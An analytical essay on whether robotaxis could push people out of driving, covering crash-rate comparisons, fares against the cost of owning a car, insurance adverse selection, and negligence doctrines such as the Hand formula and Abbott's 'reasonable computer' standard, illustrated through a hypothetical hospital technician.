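Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to the following March. But Understanding AI found that Tesla blacks out almost everything important in its crash reports, including what happened. Over roughly the same period, Zoox had five injury crashes and May Mobility, which runs small services in several American cities, had two. In one of May Mobility's crashes, the safety driver had fallen asleep with a hand on the wheel, which stopped the car from steering itself.

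Cruise is the main reason not to generalise from Waymo's safety record. In 2023 another vehicle knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise car in San Francisco. The car stopped, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's cars were driving on some of the same streets as Waymo's at the time.

China has the largest gap in the evidence. Apollo Go said in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles, but the government doesn't publish crash data, and Steven Shladover of the University of California, Berkeley, says censors remove the public's posts about crashes. In early April, Apollo Go's cars stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

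### The average driver and the careful one

The technician could accept all of Waymo's figures and still object that they don't apply to her. The average for human drivers includes people who drive drunk, send messages or fall asleep at the wheel. According to NSC's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, alcohol played a part in 30% of American traffic deaths in 2024, and speeding, distraction and fatigue are also among the leading causes. A minority of drivers or trips therefore causes a large share of the harm, and a careful driver's risk is well below the average.

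Suppose the drivers in a city have 400 injury crashes over 100 million miles, or 4 per million. Reckless or impaired people drive only 5% of the miles but have half the crashes. Everyone else has 200 crashes in 95 million miles, or about 2.1 per million. A driverless car with 3 crashes per million miles would be 25% safer than the average driver, but using it to replace a careful driver would make the roads more dangerous.

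With an 82% reduction, Waymo would have 0.72 crashes per million miles, about a third of the careful driver's rate. For careful drivers to match that, the reckless 5% would have to account for about five in six crashes. So Waymo is probably safer than most careful drivers too, at least for injuries on city streets. Nobody has measured this directly, because there are no good records of how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. The comparison is even less certain for deaths, where Waymo might not beat even the average driver.

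Careful people have lapses too. The technician ran into the back of a van, the sort of crash that a moment's inattention can cause. In the IIHS study, driverless Waymos rear-ended another vehicle twice in 50 million miles, while human drivers would have done so about 22 times.

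## Whether people could be priced out of driving

Few people would sell their car just because a machine crashes less often than they do. The argument also depends on riding becoming cheaper than driving (the other half of step 1) and on prices and insurance pushing people to stop driving (step 2). Either could happen without the other. If robotaxi rides became very cheap while driving cost the same as before, the technician would have another option and could still drive as she does now. She would be priced out only if driving itself became more expensive.

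### What a ride costs

Obi, an app that compares ride-hailing prices, collected fares for nearly 95,000 rides in and around San Francisco between late November 2025 and 1 January 2026. The averages below come from Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) and the medians from TaxiPoint.

| | Average fare | Median fare |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $19.69 | $17.25 |
| Uber | $17.47 | $14.94 |
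| Lyft | $15.47 | $12.99 |
| Tesla | $8.17 | $7.39 |

Waymo's average fare was 13% above Uber's and 27% above Lyft's, though a 15% tip would bring the Uber fare to about $20, slightly more than Waymo's. Waymo once charged 30% to 40% more than ordinary ride-hailing services, but Sherwood News reports that this premium has nearly disappeared on longer trips. The gap narrowed partly because Waymo cut its prices and partly because Uber and Lyft raised theirs.

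Tesla's fares are a poor guide to what a driverless ride costs. Obi (2026) notes that each car still carried a safety driver, so Tesla was paying for both the automation and a person. It was probably also subsidising the rides to win customers. It had only about 156 cars in the area, compared with roughly 1,000 Waymos, and its passengers waited longer.

Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August 2026. It set its prices close to the "comfort" tier of other ride-hailing services, which typically costs 20% to 40% more than a standard ride, according to Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026). In June, Waymo (2026) announced an invitation-only membership for frequent riders that gives 10% back in credit and faster pick-ups. It costs $29.99 a month in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to Popa's *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most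 frequent robotaxi riders* (2026). The credit covers the fee once a member spends about $300 a month, or roughly 15 rides at the San Francisco average.

Removing the driver hasn't made rides cheaper, even though drivers receive most of an ordinary fare. Gridwise, which tracks drivers' earnings, puts their average gross pay at $15.78 a trip in the second quarter of 2026. But drivers also use that money to buy, fuel, clean and insure their cars. A robotaxi company saves only the part that pays for the driver's time, and it has new costs, such as sensors, depots and remote staff.

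A robotaxi fare also has to cover empty miles, which made up nearly half of Waymo's driving in California last summer. Waymo is aiming for a vehicle that costs less than $50,000, according to Sacra's *Booking.com of robotaxi*. If a vehicle cost exactly $50,000 and was driven 60,000 miles a year for five years, it would cost about 17 cents a mile. Electricity and upkeep would add about 15 cents, based on the figures for private electric cars in *Your Driving Costs* (2025), an annual study by AAA, the American motoring club. The total would be about 32 cents for each mile driven, or about 61 cents for each mile with a rider. The fare would also have to cover cleaning, insurance, remote assistance, software and any profit.

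Today's fares are far above that. Waymo's average San Francisco fare comes to about $4.60 a mile, based on the 4.25 miles that Hubbard gives for its average Californian ride last summer. The figure is rough because the fares and distances come from different months and areas. According to All About Industries, the consulting firm McKinsey estimates that a robotaxi ride now costs around $8 a mile to provide, and thinks this could fall to $1.32 by 2035 if sensors, operations and maintenance get cheaper. If Waymo's costs are anywhere near $8 a mile, it is losing money on its rides even though it charges more than Uber.

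Chinese companies have lower costs. Kunde (2026) reports in *Robotaxis* that Baidu builds its RT6 robotaxi for less than $30,000, and that Pony.ai says it has cut the cost of materials for its driving system by almost 70%. Baidu in Wuhan and Pony.ai in Guangzhou also say that each vehicle now covers its own costs. These are the companies' own accounts, and a car that covers its own costs may not earn enough to pay the engineers' salaries as well. Still, they suggest that the high American figures are not a permanent feature of the technology.

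### When owning is cheaper

A car owner pays some costs however little the car moves, such as insurance, registration and most of the loss in value. Call these F dollars a year. Fuel, tyres and repairs add c dollars for each mile. A person who drives m miles a year therefore pays F + cm, while someone who rides the same distance at a fare of p dollars a mile pays pm. The two are equal when

m = F / (p − c)

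and owning is cheaper for anyone who travels further than that.

*What Is the Total Cost of Owning a Car?*, by Bradley and Myhre-Nunes, itemises the costs from AAA's 2026 study. A new car averages $2,098 a year for insurance, $802 for licence, registration and taxes, $4,422 for depreciation and $1,184 for loan interest, so the fixed annual cost, F, is about $8,506. Fuel costs 17.3 cents a mile and upkeep 11.7 cents, so the cost per mile, c, is $0.29. At 15,000 miles a year the total is about $12,860, or 86 cents a mile.

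The answer then depends almost entirely on the fare. The table below includes a fare of 35 cents a mile, which ARK Invest predicted in a white paper. ARK is an investment company that is bullish about robotaxis.

| Fare per mile | Where the fare comes from | Owning is cheaper above |
|---|---|---|
| $4.60 | Waymo, roughly, at present | 2,000 miles a year |
| $2.00 | illustration | 5,000 |
| $1.32 | McKinsey's hope for 2035 | 8,300 |
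| $0.80 | illustration | 16,700 |
| $0.35 | ARK Invest's prediction | 142,000 |

The average American vehicle covers about 11,600 miles a year, so at today's fares robotaxis make financial sense only for people who drive very little. Fares would have to fall to about $1.02 a mile before the owner of a new car with average mileage broke even by switching. At ARK Invest's fare, nearly everyone would switch, but the fare would barely cover the costs of the vehicle, electricity and upkeep calculated above, even if the car always carried a passenger.

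All About Industries gives similar thresholds for a city like Washington, D.C. Owning a car there becomes cheaper than ordinary ride-hailing above about 2,000 miles a year. Robotaxis would raise that threshold to 7,500 miles, which would make car ownership uneconomic for half the people in a big city. With AAA's costs, 7,500 miles corresponds to a fare of about $1.42 a mile, so the prediction applies to the fares of the 2030s, not those of 2026.

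Another McKinsey article, *The road to affordable autonomous mobility*, estimates that a robotaxi trip could eventually cost 20% more per mile than a private car in some settings. Twenty per cent above AAA's 86 cents is $1.03. At that fare, robotaxis would still be cheaper for people who drive less than about 11,500 miles a year, which is almost exactly the average, because a private car costs more per mile the less it is driven.

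The technician's case shows how much the result depends on details. If she travels 8,500 miles a year, mostly to work, she would pay $11,220 to ride at $1.32 a mile and $10,971 to own a new car, so keeping the car would save her $249. But if the hospital starts charging $10 a day for its remaining parking and she works 230 days a year, owning would cost about $2,050 more than riding. AAA's total doesn't include parking or the value of her time, and she might pay something to be able to read on the way to work.

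But she has probably not bought a new car lately. AAA assumes a new car driven 75,000 miles over five years, as Greenwich Free Press' *AAA* explains, while the average American car is about 13 years old. Suppose hers is paid off and costs $3,000 a year in insurance, fees and lost value, plus 35 cents a mile to run because old cars need more repairs. Driving then costs her about $6,000 a year, a little over half of what she would pay for robotaxis at $1.32 a mile. The fare would have to fall below about 70 cents a mile for her to save money by switching. As fares fall, robotaxis become cheaper than new cars long before they become cheaper than old ones, which matters because people on low incomes mostly drive old cars.

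Even then she might not switch. Digital Today reports the view of a forecaster using the name Matthew2312 that most American owners would keep their cars at 70 cents a mile. An anonymous forecaster's opinion is weak evidence, but there are reasons to think it may be right. A car in the drive is available immediately, with the child seat fitted and the tools in the boot. It also works outside the service area and costs no more to use at rush hour or in the rain. A household with two cars could switch more easily, replacing the one it uses less and keeping the other for whatever robotaxis do badly. Robotaxis could therefore greatly reduce the number of cars without leaving many households unable to drive.

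Driving has become more expensive, but robotaxis have so far had almost nothing to do with it. AAA's estimate of the yearly cost of driving rose by 11% between its 2025 and 2026 studies. The price of petrol rose by nearly 32% and average insurance went up from $1,694 to $2,098, although AAA also changed the mix of vehicles it counts. Someone who gave up driving in 2026 because of the cost would have had good reason to.

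### Fewer buyers, slowly

If many people stop driving, the things drivers need may cost more for those who carry on. A car manufacturer, for example, spreads the cost of designing a model over everyone who buys it. If the design costs $1 billion and a million people buy the car, each pays $1,000 towards it. If sales halve, each pays $2,000. The extra $1,000 is only about 2.5% of the $39,376 that AAA gives as the average price of a new vehicle. Manufacturers can also sell the same model in countries where robotaxis arrive later. Sales would have to fall much further before the lost sales raised prices more than an ordinary year of inflation does, though the choice of models would shrink sooner.

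Second-hand car prices would probably fall at first, because people who switch to robotaxis would sell their cars. That would make driving cheaper for anyone willing to buy a used one. The technician could be paying less to drive ten years into the change than she did at the start.

Repairs and lessons are more exposed, because people buy them locally. Robotaxi companies mostly maintain their cars in their own depots, so a neighbourhood garage that loses half its private customers won't be able to replace them with fleet work. If it closes, the next one may be twenty miles away. Driving instructors need little more than a car and their own time, so lessons need not cost much more when there are fewer pupils, but a small town may no longer have enough pupils to support an instructor. A shortage of lessons would do more lasting harm than a shortage of garages, because people who already drive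 can travel further for a repair, while someone who never learned can't easily switch to driving if robotaxi fares go up.

All of this would take a long time, because at the rate Americans buy new vehicles, replacing all the ones they own takes around 18 years. If the driverless share of new vehicle sales rose steadily from zero in 2030 to 100% in 2050, Americans would have bought about 40 million driverless vehicles by 2040, or 14% of the vehicles on the road. Even in 2050, at most 56% of vehicles would be driverless. New cars do more miles than old ones, so the driverless share of miles driven would rise somewhat faster, but garages and petrol stations would still have tens of millions of customers for decades.

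Robotaxis could move faster than this, since each covers far more miles than a private car. The current forecasts disagree about how much faster:

- McKinsey expects between about 1 million and 2.5 million robotaxis and driverless shuttles worldwide by 2035, according to Kunde.
- BCG (2026), another consulting firm, expects between 700,000 and 3 million.
- Goldman Sachs' *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026) expects about 6 million, up from roughly 7,000 in 2025.

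To reach Goldman Sachs' figure of 6 million cars, the world's fleet would have to almost double every year for ten years. Even if that happened, and all 6 million cars went to the United States and drove 60,000 miles a year each, they would cover about 11% of the miles Americans drive now, many of them without a passenger. McKinsey's 2.5 million cars would cover less than 5% under the same assumptions. On any of these forecasts, most Americans will still be driving themselves in 2035, unless privately owned driverless cars become common as well.

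Past forecasts have mostly been too optimistic. In April 2019 Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. In November 2026, Kunde found estimates of Tesla's fleet ranging from a few dozen to about 500. ARK Invest's white paper also expected traffic to nearly triple by 2030, which would require remarkably fast growth over four years. McKinsey has become more cautious. In 2023 it expected robotaxis to provide 8% of the world's transport by 2035, while private cars fell from 45% to 29%, according to Axios' *Private car use will decline globally, researchers project* (2023). The 2.5 million vehicles in McKinsey's new high forecast would fall far short of 8%, since they would drive less than 5% of the current mileage of the United States alone. Waymo aimed to provide a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. In mid-November Kunde noted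 that the company had not yet confirmed reaching that target, and that the most recent figure, more than 500,000, dated from April.

This record gives the technician some reason not to sell her car yet, but it doesn't prove that the current forecasts are too high. Waymo's fleet has grown quickly, and forecasters who were wrong about 2020 may have been wrong mainly about the date.

### Who leaves the insurance pool

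People who expect human driving to die out often say that soaring insurance premiums will end it. They argue that as safer machines take over, fewer and fewer human drivers will have to share the cost of human crashes.

The word "share" is mistaken because people who stop driving stop having crashes as well as paying premiums. The average cost of claims per customer depends on who leaves. For example, an insurer might have 100 customers. Eighty are careful and cost it $800 a year each in claims, and the other 20 cost $3,000 each.

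| Who gives up driving | Drivers left | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | $1,240 |
| The 20 costly drivers | 80 | $800 |
| Half of the careful drivers | 60 | $1,533 |
| Half of each group | 50 | $1,240 |

The last row has half as many drivers as the first, but the average is the same. Premiums rise only in the third row, which is an example of adverse selection, where customers who cost less to insure leave the pool and those who cost more stay. In the technician's story, her premium rises because careful drivers have left. That could happen only if careful people gave up driving at a higher rate than reckless ones.

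People might be priced out of driving if mostly low-risk drivers switch to robotaxis, because insurance premiums would rise for those who keep driving. Robotaxis can save money for people who don't drive far, and these people usually have fewer crashes in a year. Some of the people most attached to driving also like to drive fast. But nervous beginners, people with failing eyesight and people who drink are expensive to insure too, and they all have good reasons to let a machine drive. Even a drinker who keeps his car can lower insurance costs by taking a robotaxi home from the bar, because his insurer still collects his premium and avoids his riskiest trips. Nobody yet knows whether more low-risk or high-risk drivers will switch, because too few people have replaced their cars with robotaxis for the effect to appear in insurers' figures.

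Insurers also don't charge everyone the average. *Insuring Vehicles as they Transition from Human-Driven towards Autonomous*, a review of the actuarial literature, lists age, experience, driving record, past claims, type of car, location and credit score among the factors that set premiums. If the insurer in the example can tell its two groups apart, it can base careful drivers' premiums on the claims of careful drivers alone. The average may then rise to $1,533 as careful drivers leave, but the premiums of those who remain don't change.

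Accurate insurance pricing should also first push out the drivers who are most expensive to insure. With AAA's figure of $6,408 for other fixed costs and McKinsey's fare of $1.32 a mile, a driver who pays $3,000 for insurance saves money by switching if he drives less than about 9,100 miles a year, compared with about 7,000 miles for one who pays $800. High premiums would then lead the most dangerous drivers to stop, roughly as supporters of driverless cars hope.

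Insurers can't tell everyone apart, though. Two people of the same age with clean records and similar cars may drive very differently but pay much the same. Within such a group, risks really are pooled, and there is a real danger that careful drivers will leave. In theory, their leaving can raise the price, which makes more of them leave. If the insurer in the example charged one price and half the careful drivers left, the price would rise to $1,533. If that made 20 more leave, it would rise to $1,900. With all the careful drivers gone, it would be $3,000.

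This kind of spiral is a known danger in voluntary health insurance, where a healthy person can drop the policy and live as before. A driver who drops car insurance legally has to stop driving, which is a much bigger step. The first increase in the example is $293 a year, about 2% of the cost of running a new car. At a fare of $1.32, it would move the break-even by only 285 miles a year, so only drivers already within 285 miles of the break-even would switch to robotaxis. Drivers would usually stop switching long before the spiral reached $3,000.

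### Other pressures on premiums

Premiums could still rise for other reasons. The average repair now costs more than $4,700, up over 96% since 2009, according to an industry analyst quoted in Axios' *Insurers weigh who to blame when a self-driving car crashes*. Much of that comes from the sensors, cameras and chips in newer vehicles. A driver who hits a robotaxi may have to pay for many of these parts at once, so a human mistake could cost more as robotaxis become common, even if people make fewer mistakes. Courts could also award more against human drivers if judges and juries come to see driving as a careless choice.

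Insurance could also become more expensive if fewer people drive, because insurers would have fewer customers to cover their fixed costs. If an insurer spends $100 million a year on computers, offices and actuaries, each customer pays $100 towards that when there are a million customers, and $200 when there are half a million. Insurers can limit the increase by merging, or by selling home insurance from the same office.

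Driverless cars would also save human drivers some money. Part of a careful person's premium covers crashes that other people cause, for example when the other driver is uninsured. Suppose this part is $200 out of $800. If driverless cars replaced half of the traffic and caused 80% fewer crashes than the drivers they replaced, the $200 would fall to $120. In these invented numbers, the $80 saved would offset most of the extra $100 for overheads, so the technician's premium would hardly change.

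Regulators slow increases in premiums. American insurers generally need a state's approval to raise their rates, and have to justify the increase with their losses and projected costs. This protects drivers from sudden jumps, but it can't keep premiums below the cost of claims for long, because insurers would stop selling policies. Most states have arrangements to find cover for drivers no insurer wants, usually at a high price.

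Premiums have been rising steeply anyway. The actuarial review quotes an insurance agency's estimate that American rates rose by more than 43% in the few years up to 2024. It also cites a study by Grace, Leverty and Powell that traced earlier increases to the cost of claims rather than to insurers' profits. As premiums rose, the share of American drivers without insurance went up from 11% in 2019 to 14% in 2022, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management figures in the same review. Many people who are priced out of lawful driving evidently keep driving. Insured drivers then pay more to cover crashes with the uninsured, which pushes a few more people to drop their own policies.

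Drivers with poor credit also pay 75% more on average than those with good credit, however well they drive, according to the review. If insurance pushed large numbers of people off the road, low-income drivers with clean records would be priced out before rich drivers with a few minor accidents. This is a stronger objection to leaving the matter to insurers than the claim that premiums must rise sharply for everyone.

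### Cheaper miles for machines

Insurers have begun to charge less when the car drives itself. In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade announced that it would cut its price per mile by about half for Tesla owners while Full Self-Driving (Supervised) was in use, starting in Arizona. That system still needs a driver, so people get the discount for using assistance features while they remain behind the wheel. If anything, this makes it cheaper for them to keep the car.

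Such discounts may grow when cars no longer need a driver's attention, since responsibility for crashes would probably shift to the manufacturer or the software company. The owner's policy might then cover little more than theft, hail and the occasional trip with a person at the wheel. One obstacle, according to the Axios report on insurers, is that insurers set prices from years of records about how people drive, while a software update can change how a car drives overnight. Another is that carmakers control the data that would show whether the person or the system was driving when a crash happened. For now, cars with automated systems must meet the same minimum insurance requirements as other cars.

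Insurers can discount automated miles without charging more for manual ones. If automated driving leads to half as many claims, the insurer collects half as much and pays out half as much, and other customers are unaffected. But manual miles could still become more expensive to insure, depending on which miles people automate.

Say the technician and her neighbour each drive 10,000 miles a year. For both, 6,000 are easy motorway miles that cost the insurer 4 cents each in claims, and 4,000 are city miles that cost 14 cents each. Each driver therefore costs the insurer $800 a year, an average of 8 cents a mile. The neighbour then buys a car that drives itself on the motorway and halves the claims there, which reduces his cost to $680. The remaining manual miles, his 4,000 in the city and all 10,000 of the technician's, cost an average of 9.7 cents each. If the insurer charges everybody that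 rate for manual miles, the technician's premium rises from $800 to $971, although she drives exactly as she did before. The neighbour pays $509, less than the $680 he costs the insurer.

This is adverse selection among miles instead of people, and it could start well before many people stop driving. It would fall on people who can't afford a newer car. An insurer could avoid it by charging separately for motorway and city miles, but it would need to know where the technician drives, and she might not want to share that.

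## How courts could turn against human drivers

Courts could push people out of driving without a new statute by ruling that choosing to drive at all was careless. The van owner's lawyer in the technician's story hoped for such a ruling.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

In Britain and the United States, someone injured in a crash usually has to prove that the driver was negligent, meaning that the driver caused the harm by taking less care than a reasonable person would. A driver who took enough care owes nothing, however bad the injury.

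The best-known account of how much care is enough comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the afternoon before, so nobody noticed the leak and it sank. Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that the owner should have taken a precaution if

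B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the harm. The court decided that someone should have been aboard during working hours, and left the owner to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so in practice P × L has to mean the expected harm the precaution would prevent. Suppose the technician has a car that can drive itself, but takes the wheel for a 10-mile trip. Suppose also that human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles, that self-driving cars would have 82% fewer (Waymo's estimate for its own cars), and that each crash does $200,000 of harm.

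- Her chance of an injury crash on the trip is 10 × 4 / 1,000,000, or 1 in 25,000.
- Letting the car drive would remove 82% of that chance, or about 1 in 30,500.
- Multiplied by $200,000, that comes to about $6.60.

Under the formula, she is negligent if letting the car drive would have cost her less than $6.60. For a careful driver, at the invented rate used earlier of 2.1 crashes per million miles, that threshold falls to about $2.80. A court might also leave out the harm she risks to herself, since someone else is suing. If that were half of the total harm, the threshold would fall further, to $1.40.

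These are small sums, but pressing a button costs even less. The burden is then mostly the loss of things without a price, such as the pleasure of driving or the chance to keep in practice. Hand seems to have been willing to count such things. In an earlier case, *Conway v. O'Brien* (1940), he weighed the risk against "the interest which he must sacrifice to avoid the risk", as quoted on the legal database vLex. In the *Anna C* case he also remarked that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", because even an attendant who lives aboard has to go ashore sometimes.

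If lost enjoyment counts as a burden, whether it is negligent to drive yourself depends on the trip. Someone who would gladly pay $10 to drive along a coast road herself is not negligent under the formula. On a commute in heavy traffic, she might pay to avoid driving, in which case she has no burden to weigh against the risk. But a jury that sees photographs of an injured cyclist may disregard the driver's enjoyment.

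She has another possible defence. When someone goes for a Sunday drive, courts normally consider how carefully they drove, not whether the trip was necessary. A judge who sees manual driving as an activity of its own, like riding a horse, might apply the same test to her, but one who sees it as the more dangerous of two ways to reach the hospital probably wouldn't.

All this assumes that her car can drive itself. If it can't, she might take a robotaxi instead. At Waymo's current San Francisco fares, the 10 miles would cost about $46, against $3.50 in running costs for her old car, so the burden would be $42.50. Even at McKinsey's hoped-for fare of $1.32 a mile, it would be $9.70. If we ignore the robotaxi's empty miles, the fare would have to fall below about $1 a mile before the formula counted against her.

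### Radios on tugboats

A second opinion by Hand shows why a court might find driving unreasonable even if the driver argues that nearly everyone else still drives.

In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. A radio forecast at ten o'clock one evening predicted stronger winds, but neither tug had a working receiver. Around midnight they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered, and the next day each lost a barge in a gale. The captains owned the broken radios themselves, and only one company on that coast routinely equipped its tugs with radios. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to prudence, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device and that courts have the last word. The court held the tugs liable.

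So an injured person could argue that a driver should have given up driving even while most people still drive. The comparison with driverless systems is limited, though, because a radio receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, and it left the captain in charge with better information about the weather. Automatic emergency braking is more like the tugboat radio because it leaves the driving to the driver. Courts therefore seem more likely to fault people for switching it off before they fault anyone for driving.

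The court also had evidence that a radio would have made a difference. Other captains had taken shelter after a milder forecast that morning, and the captain of one of the two tugs testified that he would certainly have done so if he had received the evening forecast. The van's owner would likewise have to show that a machine would have prevented this particular crash. That should be fairly easy if the technician ran into the back of the van, since driverless Waymos rarely do that. It would be much harder if the van had pulled out in front of her.

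### Two kinds of lawsuit

Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard, philosophers at Monash University in Australia, think lawsuits could lead to a ban on manual driving. Their paper *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017) describes two ways this might begin.

In one scenario, a person takes the wheel of a car with an up-to-date driverless system and badly injures somebody, who sues, arguing that it was negligent to take the wheel at all. Sparrow and Howard expect this argument to succeed if the system was much less likely to crash than a human driver, either in general or in the situation that led to the injury. Driving such a car by hand would then be a serious legal risk, and they think political pressure for a ban would follow.

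In the other, the injured person sues the manufacturer for selling a car that people can drive. She would claim that manual control is a design defect, a flaw that makes the maker liable because a safer design was feasible. Once machines are safer than human drivers, the maker can foresee that some buyers will take the wheel and hurt people. Sparrow and Howard add that even the driver might sue the maker for giving her the option. A contract with the buyer might block the driver's claim, but it couldn't bind a pedestrian who hadn't signed it.

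The second kind of lawsuit, against manufacturers, could affect more people. If one driver loses in court, others can still choose to drive and take the risk, and their insurers may cover it. But a manufacturer that loses has a reason to remove the steering wheel from every car it sells, including those bought by people who would have accepted the risk.

Sparrow and Howard consider the objection that the public has never demanded speed limiters, though these would also save many lives. They answer that people will have less sympathy for drivers who refuse a driverless system, because it offers them something, whereas a speed limiter takes something away. This is plausible for commuters but less so for people who enjoy driving, because a rule against driving would take more from them than a speed limiter does.

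### The "reasonable computer"

In *The Reasonable Computer*, Ryan Abbott (2018), a law professor at the University of Surrey, proposes changing the standard by which courts judge drivers. Once machines are safer than people and practical to use, courts would compare a driver's conduct with what a machine would have done. In Abbott's example, a driver is going at 40 mph on a dry road when a child runs out 150 feet ahead. If an automated version of the same car would have stopped in about 100 feet, the driver would be liable for hitting the child, even if no human could have stopped in time.

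Courts could instead keep the reasonable person standard and decide that a reasonable person would have let the car drive. Abbott thinks this would work less well, because a machine may be better in general but worse in some conditions. For example, a careful driver might skid on black ice and hit someone, when the automated system is ten times safer than a person overall but only half as safe on ice.

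| What the court compares | Child runs out, too close for any human to stop | Careful driver skids on black ice |
|---|---|---|
| The driver with a reasonable person | Not liable | Not liable |
| The driver with a machine | Liable | Not liable, if the machine would have skidded too |
| The decision to drive with a reasonable person's decision | Liable | Liable, according to Abbott |

The last entry is doubtful. An injured person normally has to prove that the careless choice caused the harm, and choosing to drive didn't cause it if the machine would have skidded too. The two tests may therefore differ less in practice than Abbott suggests.

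Under Abbott's proposal, the injured person would first have to show that a machine could have done the task and that using one was practicable. The new standard would not apply to drivers if no such system existed, if one was unavailable to them or too expensive, or if there was an overriding reason not to use one, such as a law requiring a human operator. The technician would be exempt for now, because her car is old and robotaxis are expensive. But her case for exemption would weaken as fares fell and the robotaxi service area expanded to her street.

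Abbott argues that the change is smaller than it looks, because courts already hold people to a standard that some of them can't meet. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837, the defence argued that a man of low intelligence should not have to show ordinary prudence, and the court disagreed. In a later American case, a 77-year-old man with poor sight and hearing was held liable for running over a seven-year-old boy, because an ordinary driver could have stopped. If slow reactions didn't excuse the 77-year-old, Abbott sees no reason why they should excuse everyone else once machines react faster.

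A standard that most people can meet is still different from one that nobody can. The old man could have left the driving to others, and a court could fairly say he should have known his limits. If courts judged everyone by the machine, even the best driver would sometimes be liable after doing everything right. Abbott accepts this, and says the rule would make people "essentially strictly liable", meaning they would pay for the harm they caused whether or not they were at fault. A court could order the technician to pay on that basis without finding her careless. Whether that seems fair depends largely on whether negligence law exists to assign blame or to prevent accidents and compensate victims.

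Abbott would keep manual driving legal, partly out of respect for freedom, but expects insurance for it to become prohibitively expensive compared with cover for driverless cars. That may be an exaggeration, because drivers are already liable for crashes that are their fault, and the new standard would add only crashes they cause without fault. If an insurer now pays out $600 a year for an average customer's mistakes, and the new standard made customers liable for a quarter more crashes, the cost would rise to $750. Drivers would dislike the increase, but not many would sell their cars because of it. Premiums would rise much further only if courts also awarded more money for each injury.

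### Obstacles

Abbott repeated the proposal in a book chapter, *Reasonable Robots* (2020), but courts still judge drivers by human ability. The lawsuits that Sparrow and Howard described were hypothetical.

The first of those lawsuits also requires an unusual situation, in which a person drove a car that could have done all the driving itself. Robotaxi passengers don't drive, and people using Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) have to supervise it, so neither group is likely to end up in that situation. Carmakers are still putting much of their effort into supervised systems. *2027 will be the UK's year of the self-driving car* (McNamara, 2026) describes BMW and Renault racing Chinese companies to sell "L2++" cars, an industry label for advanced level 2. These cars still need a driver's supervision, so someone who drives one by hand has only turned down some assistance.

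Even a case with the right facts may settle before a court rules. In December 2017 a motorcyclist in San Francisco ran into a Cruise car that was driving itself. The police blamed the motorcyclist, but General Motors still settled his lawsuit, on terms his lawyer called satisfactory. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, wonder whether the company feared bad publicity or how a jury would view an exotic technology. An insurer defending a human driver might settle for similar reasons, especially if losing would set an expensive precedent for its other customers.

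The claim against manufacturers faces a more specific difficulty. Out of respect for consumer choice, American courts have generally rejected arguments that a whole category of product is defective because the customer should have bought a different one. A court could reject a claim about cars with steering wheels for the same reason. The manufacturer could also argue that human control is a safety feature. When Toyota's customers sued over cars that accelerated unexpectedly, they relied heavily on the lack of a system that let the brake pedal override the electronics, and the litigation ended in a $1.5 billion settlement. A company that removed the steering wheel to avoid lawsuits over human driving might be sued for leaving people unable to override the car.

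Juries may also distrust driverless cars. Marchant and Bazzi, who teach law and computing at Arizona State University, predict from studies of jurors that juries will treat these cars particularly harshly. People tend to overestimate unfamiliar risks that they can't control. After a crash, they tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was, and an expert can usually point to a few lines of code that would have prevented it. Jurors may also be angry if they learn that a company weighed safety against cost, although every manufacturer has to do so. In 1999 a jury awarded $4.9 billion against General Motors over a fuel tank, after hearing that a safer design would have cost $8.59 more per vehicle.

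A good overall safety record may not protect the maker of a driverless car. General Motors once argued that its pickup trucks with side-mounted fuel tanks were safer overall, even if they caught fire slightly more often in side collisions. Juries mostly ignored this argument and considered only the kind of crash in the case. Marchant and Bazzi expect courts to compare a driverless car mainly with other driverless cars, so its maker might lose even if a human driver would have done worse.

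Other evidence in the same article is more favourable to machines. One legal scholar thinks juries would accept a driverless car that testing showed to be at least twice as safe as a human driver. People surveyed in China would tolerate cars four or five times safer, but would broadly accept them only if they were about a hundred times safer. Waymo's 82% reduction makes its cars about five and a half times safer when measured by injuries, which meets the first two standards but falls far short of the third.

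Jurors who distrust driverless cars are less likely to blame the technician for not using one. But hindsight could also hurt her. Once somebody is in hospital, jurors may judge her failure to press a button as harshly as they would a few missing lines of code. Marchant and Bazzi were also writing in 2020, when hardly any jurors could have ridden in a driverless car. A juror in San Francisco who takes one to work every day might trust them more.

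Liability could also slow the arrival of driverless cars. Abbott points out that a person generally pays only for harm caused by carelessness, while a machine's maker can be liable even without being careless. On the figures used earlier, a driverless car does about 14 cents of harm a mile. If its operator had to pay for all of it, including crashes that other people caused, that would add nearly half to the 32 cents a mile estimated earlier for the vehicle, electricity and upkeep. A human driver does 80 cents of harm a mile on the same assumptions, but victims, drivers and their insurers bear nearly all of it, rather than the carmaker. The safer product could therefore be more expensive to sell. Abbott would address this by making safer-than-human machines liable only for negligence, while raising the standard for people.

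### The British approach

Britain has instead changed the law for people who let the car drive. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a legal role called the "user-in-charge" for someone who sits where they could control an authorised car while it drives itself. They commit no offence through the way the car drives. If it jumps a red light, they can't be prosecuted, whereas someone who jumps one while driving manually still can be.

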